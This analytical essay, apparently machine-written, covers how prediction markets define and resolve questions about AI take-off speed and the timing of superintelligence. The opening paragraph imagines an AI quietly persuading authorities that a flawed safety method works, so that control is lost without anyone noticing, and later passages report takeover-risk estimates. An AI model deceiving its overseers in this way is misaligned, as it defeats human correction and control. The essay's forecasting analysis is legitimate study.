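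The decisive moment in a take-off could pass without any conquest or any change in world output. Suppose an AI's developers have used a faulty safety method, and a few researchers have noticed. The AI might only have to help persuade the authorities that the method works and that the critics are paranoid, which plenty of respected people will probably be saying anyway. Nobody might realise for years what had happened. Governments could also hoard their best AI in a kind of cold war, so that its power grew without much of it reaching the market.

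Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it was fairly clear that their influence would spread. Yet growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. He admitted that the analogy is loose, but it shows that a huge shift in power can come well before a huge rise in production.

He wanted to judge take-off by conditions in the period before the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures give warning, how worried people are, and whether the most advanced AI belongs to one project or many. His proposal is closer to what matters for safety, but forecasters would find it hard to settle a bet on it, and he conceded that it was imprecise. Mowshowitz lists separate forecasts for the time to a capability, to an effect in the physical world and to the point of no return, so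 he doesn't have to choose one measure.

Like world output, the Manifold market can miss a hidden loss of control. Such a loss is arguably the largest political change possible, but if nobody noticed it, Nim would have no grounds for counting it. An ASI might exist for six months without obvious disruption, and the correct answer would then appear to be "After 2030 / Never".

### From an idea to a visible change

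Even a well-behaved ASI could be slow to change the world. It might design a better battery in an afternoon, but engineers would still have to test how samples age, get permits and build a factory. Customers would then have to replace products that still work.

The market's examples differ greatly in how much of this work they involve:

| Example in the market | Work left once an ASI has the idea | Possible within the window? |
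|---|---|---|
| Old problem in mathematics | Checking the proof | Yes |
| Old problem in physics | Checking the answer against existing data, or running a new experiment | Yes, if the data exist |
| Mass layoffs or automation of office work | Testing the AI and reorganising the company | Yes, at some companies |
| Big advance in medicine or nanotechnology | Laboratory work, then trials or manufacturing | Only if a laboratory result is enough |
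| Fusion or new renewable energy | Experiments, permits, factories and construction | Very unlikely |

Layoffs can be the quickest economic change, because a company can announce them before its software has replaced anyone. Nim might then have to decide whether the layoffs were caused by an ASI or only by expectations of what it would do.

The examples that avoid the lag would barely show up in output. A proof has no market price, and layoffs might even reduce output for a while if the people who lose their jobs do not find others. So the events that most easily meet the market's second condition would count for almost nothing under Christiano's definition.

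An ASI could shorten some of the delays by finding new uses for existing factories, writing permit applications overnight or designing trials that need fewer patients. Yudkowsky thought a powerful enough AI would not wait for officials' approval. But testing whether a drug is safe after a year of use takes a year, unless the ASI can predict the result so well that regulators accept the prediction instead. Chip shortages, which could limit AI research, would also limit adoption.

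### Two take-offs that the measures classify differently

In the following invented futures, the first AGI appears in January 2028 and experts agree on the date. The table gives the growth in world output for each calendar year.

| Year | Early ASI, gradual growth | Late ASI, sudden growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 4% | 3% |
| 2029 | 8% | 4% |
| 2030 | 15% | 5% |
| 2031 | 25% | 12% |
| 2032 | 35% | 120% |
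| 2033 | 60% | – |
| 2034 | 110% | – |

**Early ASI, gradual growth.** An ASI arrives in April 2028. By June, it has solved a famous problem in physics, and several banks have used it to replace thousands of staff. Both of Nim's conditions are met inside the window, so this counts as a fast take-off in the market. Change is much slower outside offices and laboratories, because governments approve new drugs and power stations one at a time and robot factories have to wait for parts. World output grows 2.1-fold in the four years from the start of 2029 to the end of 2032, and doesn't double within a single year until 2034, so take-off is slow by Christiano's definition.

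**Late ASI, sudden growth.** Researchers take until March 2030 to turn the AGI into an ASI. The market's window closed in July 2028, so the take-off was too slow for Nim. Governments keep the ASI out of most of the economy until late 2031, though it helps to build automated factories. Construction counts towards output, so growth reaches 12 per cent in 2031. In 2032 the factories open and start making more factories, and output more than doubles. Output had grown only 1.26-fold in the previous four years, so the take-off is fast by Christiano's definition.

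The second future is harder to believe, because governments would have to release the technology almost all at once and a lot of new capacity would have to start up within months. The first requires only a capable machine and a world that changes slowly. If Moll and Imas are right about the lags, even the first future's growth figures are far too high.

### Christiano's forecasts of November 2026

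By November 2026, Christiano headed the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, and had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. That month he gave the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto. He opened the first by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He saw meaningful risk even within six to 12 months.

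In the second lecture, he said there was "really no evidence" that AI progress would slow in the next four years, according to *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Scott, 2026). He argued that October's advances in mathematics had surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same happened in machine learning. He said machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but companies are investing much more in automating it.

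In an interview published on 16 November, Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year on the current trajectory, if developers do not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He meant AI "much better than humans at almost everything", which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. He put the risk of a takeover in the same year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly higher than 10 per cent if developers took no precautions that slowed them much. He was speaking for himself and not for the board.

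His main short-term worry was that automating AI research could rapidly increase the amount and quality of the labour that goes into it. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he cited the mathematical results and METR's findings at Anthropic as evidence. He wanted laboratories to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which he thought would take months, possibly a year. If they followed his advice, the one-in-three estimate would no longer apply.

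That estimate is for a date, so it doesn't give the chance of a six-month take-off. If experts later dated the first AGI to September 2026, a superintelligence in October 2027 would fall well within Christiano's year but seven months too late for Nim's market.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, comments that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. That seems right about the danger Christiano describes, in which people lose control of automated research and what it produces, but it is less convincing about the economy. In 2018, Christiano expected weaker AI to transform the world before extremely powerful AI arrived. Superintelligence by November 2027 would leave hardly any time for that. After three years of 3 per cent growth, output would have to rise by 84 per cent in the fourth year to complete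 a four-year doubling.

Christiano now sees perhaps a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence will come before the growth he once expected to precede it. His estimate for a fast take-off had already risen to 40 or 50 per cent, which suggests that he had been moving in this direction for some time. Such a future could still count as slow under the 2018 definition if factories, permits and adoption held growth back after superintelligence arrived, and output took four years to double before it doubled in one. Christiano's growth forecast would then have been right, but for a reason much closer to Yudkowsky's.

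## Who decides the dates, and what a market price shows

No statistical office records the arrival of the first AGI or superintelligence the way it records economic output, so somebody has to decide when each appeared. In Nim's market, the AGI date depends on an expert consensus, but nobody is responsible for establishing one. Others have tried polls, panels and councils, or have written questions that don't require a date for AGI.

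### A monthly poll

Steve Sokolowski's Manifold market *Will six months or fewer elapse* relies on monthly polls of the site's users. They vote on whether weak AGI exists and, in a second poll planned from September 2024, on whether weak superintelligence exists. Neither poll defines its term, except that a "weak" system need not be able to manipulate the physical world, so the market does not use Metaculus's four tests for weak AGI. The clock starts in the first month in which more users answer yes than no about AGI. The market resolves NO if seven or more months pass before the same happens for superintelligence, and YES otherwise.

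Sokolowski considers this more scientific than letting one person choose the criteria. It also means nobody has to work out when a company created its system. When he opened the market, a third of respondents already believed in weak AGI, and his trend line projected a majority in February 2025. If that projection had been right, the market would have resolved YES only if most users also believed in a superintelligence by August 2025.

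The market also resolves YES if superintelligence gets a majority in its poll before AGI does. This can happen, even though any superintelligence is also an AGI, because the two polls can attract different voters. For example, if 49 of 100 voters say yes to AGI and 21 of 40 say yes to superintelligence, only superintelligence has a majority.

Monthly polls also make the six-month limit imprecise. Suppose each poll takes place on the first of the month. If most users come to believe in AGI on 2 January and in superintelligence on 31 July, the polls record the changes on 1 February and 1 August, so the official gap is six months although the real one was almost seven. If users instead change their minds on 31 January and 2 August, the official gap is seven months although the real one was just over six. A gap of six and a half months has about an even chance of counting as fast.

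Chance matters too when opinion is almost evenly split, because the first majority counts even if it vanishes a month later. If 48 per cent of users believed in AGI and each poll reached a fresh random sample of 100, the chance of a majority would be about 31 per cent in a single poll and about 89 per cent in at least one of six. Real polls probably attract many of the same voters each month, so their results should swing less.

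Even perfect polls would only measure when users change their minds. Suppose a company creates an AGI in January 2027 and a superintelligence in January 2028. If users take ten months to accept the AGI but only one to accept the superintelligence, the gap between the polls is three months, so a twelve-month take-off counts as fast. A trader on Manifold's *Will we have an AGI as smart as a "generally educated human"* similarly objected that the market mixed up whether AI would become good at conversation with whether the average user would then call it AGI in a poll.

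Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?* relies on a poll. Its creator makes the good point that nobody knows which definition of AGI people will eventually settle on. A poll can follow the meaning of the word as it changes, so it is a reasonable way to forecast opinion but a poor way to forecast when a machine will reach a given level of capability.

### An expert panel

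For several years, a great deal of money depended on who could declare that AGI existed. In 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was reached. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened (Fortune, 2025).

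On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. According to OpenAI (2025), verification would end their revenue-sharing agreement. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise run through 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 in any case, including models created after AGI.

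The panel would act only once OpenAI had declared AGI, so the company still controlled the earliest possible date. The standard the panel would have applied is also unclear. In February 2026, the companies said the contractual definition had not changed, but the only known version is the leaked $100 billion profit test, which would take accounting expertise more than AI expertise to check.

The arrangement lasted one day short of six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentioned neither AGI nor a panel, and Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied. The companies said they wanted more certainty, which they got without defining AGI any better. GPT-6 Astra came out four months after the announcement, so no panel had to decide whether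 Brockman's remarks counted as a declaration of AGI.

A panel like this could give a market a clear start date, but it might not verify the AGI until months after its creation. A market would also need a verdict on superintelligence, which the October agreement did not provide for.

### A resolution council

*AI safety forecasting questions*, by Sempere, David Mathers, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, proposes a "resolution council" that would make a subjective judgement when a question has no other source for its answer. Open Philanthropy commissioned the paper's list of questions, many of which ask for the council's best estimate of some quantity. The council would not have to wait for a company to declare anything. It could also decide whether a system *would* pass a test that nobody had run, so Metaculus's date for weak AGI would not be delayed because nobody had tested a system on one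 old Atari game.

One question on the list, about take-off speed, asks how long it will take to get from automating 15 per cent of labour to automating 60 per cent. Sempere and his co-authors measure automation by the human hours still needed to produce the kinds of output that people produced in 2023. They expected that resolving the question might take a small research project, and marked it as possibly unresolvable. They say a version based on what AI *could* automate, which is closer to Davidson's measure, would be even harder to resolve.

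Another question on the list is how many laboratories will falsely claim to have produced AGI. As a rough guide, a claim is false if humans can do any intellectual task that the AI cannot. This criterion is close to Toby Walsh's test for Astra.

A council could also answer with a probability, if the trading site allowed it. If its members were 70 per cent sure that a superintelligence had arrived in time, YES shares would pay 0.70 mana each. This suits a vague threshold better than a forced yes or no, but traders would then be betting on the council's confidence. In discussing one question on extinction risk, Sempere and co-authors also warn that a council would not necessarily know more than the forecasters.

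### Markets on an intelligence explosion

A question about an intelligence explosion does not need a date for AGI. Manifold's *Will there be an intelligence explosion before 2035?* requires strong evidence that AI has passed the AGI threshold and entered a rapid cycle of self-improvement, with profound effects on society. Superintelligence does not have to arrive by the deadline, as long as AI is clearly heading there. A brief jump beyond human ability followed by a plateau would not count.

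The rules don't require AI to improve itself without people, so METR's findings at Anthropic would be useful evidence for YES. A trader would still have to show that AI had passed the AGI threshold, but not when it did. The creator sets no limit in months, so an explosion that took four years could count.

Manifold's *5-Year Super-Exponential Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* has more precise rules, but they could exclude a fast take-off unless several years of gentler acceleration came first. AI's capabilities must grow at an accelerating rate for at least five consecutive years, largely because of AI's own work. In the earlier example, where the first doubling takes two months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the last, even an endless series would take only 2 / (1 − 0.7) = 6.7 months. If each doubling took 0.8 times as long as the last, the first would have to take a full year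 for the series to last five years.

### Why a price can be far from the probability

The 2035 market stood at 59 per cent in January 2025, with 12 traders and 560 mana traded. One trader bought 100 mana of YES, complained that the rules left something out, then admitted reading them too quickly. The five-year market stood at 48 per cent in December 2025, after one person had traded five mana. In the yearly poll market, which had six traders, each year from 2026 to 2035 stood between 6 and 10 per cent, roughly what one would expect if the traders had no view on the date.

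More traders would not solve every problem, because a long wait discourages people from correcting a price. A comment on Astral Codex Ten, apparently from somebody on Manifold's team, conceded that long-term markets can be inaccurate because tying up money for ten years is not worth it. Suppose that a trader gives an event a probability p, must wait t years for the result and could earn a return r elsewhere. Ignoring risk, the trader should buy YES only if the price is below

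p / (1 + r)^t

and NO only if it is above

1 − (1 − p) / (1 + r)^t

If p is 10 per cent, the wait is five years and the return is 5 per cent, those limits are 8 and 29 per cent. The trader has no reason to correct any price in between, including the 20 per cent price of "Before 2030" in Nim's market in February 2026. The comment suggested loans as a possible remedy, since traders could then use their money elsewhere while they waited.

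Winnings might also be worth less if the event happens. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives the example of a question on whether people will get unimaginable wealth. Traders have an incentive to bet "no", because the prize would mean little if the answer were "yes". Extinction has the same effect, because nobody could collect the winnings. A trader on another Manifold market pointed out that anyone who expected superintelligence to wipe out humanity should bet on a late date for solving alignment instead.

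If a mana is worth w times as much after a fast take-off as it would be otherwise, a trader who gives the take-off a probability p should be willing to bet either way at a price of

pw / (pw + 1 − p)

If p is 50 per cent and w is a quarter, that price is 20 per cent. Play money weakens this effect because mana buys little in any future, but it also gives people less reason to research their bets. The long wait can leave the price of an unlikely event too high, while the falling value of winnings pushes it down, so no simple correction will recover the true probability.

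Traders must also predict the judge. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required industry experts to agree that AI had reached it. One user refused to bet because such experts are biased. Another put 500 mana on NO because of Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified system" rule, which come from Metaculus's question. Suppose that a fast take-off has a 10 per cent chance, that Nim would recognise a real one 70 per cent of the time, and that Nim would wrongly accept a false one 5 per cent of the time. The chance of a YES ruling is:

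0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.115

A price of 11.5 per cent would look accurate, but mistaken rulings would account for almost two-fifths of it.

Careful wording reduces such problems but doesn't eliminate them. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) report that Metaculus has annulled about 8 per cent of its questions. They also tested AI judges on questions that ran for a few months, mostly about politics, economics and current events. An expert checked 100 of the rulings and found four errors. Questions about AGI would be much harder to judge, because nobody publishes an official answer for the AI to look up.

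### Track records

Manifold says its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability, and that it did about as well as the website FiveThirtyEight on the 2022 US midterm elections. An election has a clear result within months, so success there is weak evidence of accuracy on vague questions that take years to resolve. Nobody can yet check how well markets predict fast take-offs.

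The record of long-range forecasts in other fields is mixed. Sempere quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell towards chance about five years out. In a more encouraging later study, experts who forecast slow-moving variables in world politics 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so zero is perfect and always answering "50 per cent" scores 0.25.

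A low Brier score can also come from easy questions. If something happens 7.6 per cent of the time, a forecaster who always says 7.6 per cent will score 0.07 without being able to tell one case from another. Sempere gives a related warning about a catastrophe with a 2 per cent chance of happening each year. It takes 50 years on average to arrive, and until then the people who say "zero" have the best record. Forecasters who learned on short questions that things change slowly might therefore do badly on take-off.

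Good short-term forecasters disagree about AI. Sempere's forecasting group, Samotsvety, expected more transformative change than the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute chose for its existential risk survey. So a market's price may depend as much on who trades as on the evidence.

### What prices are still good for

Sempere still thinks forecasting does reasonably well compared with alternatives such as abstract books, research reports and deference to well-known thinkers. A price comes with a number and a date, so it is easier to check later than a pundit's claim that something will happen "soon".

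Changes in a price can be more informative than its level. If the market's rules and the time until it pays out stay roughly the same, many of the distortions affect the old and new prices alike. Comparing prices works best in a large market, where one careless bet matters less. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* had 309 traders and about 230,000 mana traded when it stood at 3 per cent in May 2026. But a moderator had edited its description in November 2025, so prices from before and after that date may not be directly comparable.

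Another approach, which Sempere recommends for vague subjects, is to combine several overlapping questions that define AGI differently. If the forecast chance of a short gap rose on Nim's market, Sokolowski's and Metaculus at once, a quirk in one set of rules would be unlikely to explain the rise. The extra questions take more work to write, and forecasters may find them dull.

### A redrafted question

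A clearer version of Nim's question might read as follows: *Will somebody create a superintelligence within six months of the first AGI?*

- **AGI:** An AI system that meets the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold, outperforming 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, though it need not be on sale.
- **Superintelligence:** An AI system that outperforms the best living specialist in each of those occupations, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at any cost.
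- **Judge:** Nine named researchers, none of whom works for an AI company or owns shares in one, decide by majority vote. Named substitutes replace any who leave.
- **Backdating:** Each date is the day on which the developer finished the qualifying version, according to records it shows the judges. Without such records, the date of public release counts. The judges rule once, on 30 June 2033, and later evidence changes nothing.
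- **Answers:** "Fast" means that the first AGI appears by 31 December 2030 and a superintelligence follows within six months. "Never" means that the first AGI appears by that date but no superintelligence follows in time. "No AGI yet" covers everything else.

The AGI threshold takes a lot of work to test, because somebody has to compare the AI with professionals in every occupation. A single occupation in which AI still falls short can also delay the recorded date of the first AGI, which could make the take-off look shorter than it was. The superintelligence threshold is lower than Bostrom's, since beating the best specialists by a small margin is enough. Dropping Nim's disruptive-change condition avoids many arguments about causes, but forecasting whether the world changed would then need a separate market.

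The wording of a question can still be disputed when its threshold is precise. Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* specifies the score an AI needs, but its creator had to explain that "by" 2027 meant before 2027 began.

The judges would need to be paid and to be patient, and the ban on ties to AI companies would exclude many of the people who know the systems best. Traders would still be betting partly on the judges' opinions, but they would know who the judges were.

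Because the backdating rule depends on companies' records, a company that hid an early AGI could make its take-off look faster. The late ruling allows two years for evidence to emerge after the last possible window closes, but it extends the wait to about six and a half years from December 2026. The trader in the earlier example, still assuming a 10 per cent probability and a 5 per cent return, would now have no reason to trade at any price between 7 and 34 per cent.

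The separate "Never" answer is possible because, as in Nim's market, only the first AGI counts. Exactly one of the three answers must be right, so Manifold can make their prices add up to 100 per cent. If "Fast" were priced at 12 per cent, "Never" at 48 and "No AGI yet" at 40, the implied chance of a fast take-off, given AGI by the end of 2030, would be 12 / (12 + 48), or 20 per cent. Nim's prices are not enough to calculate that figure. However, the new question does not cover any take-off that begins after 2030.
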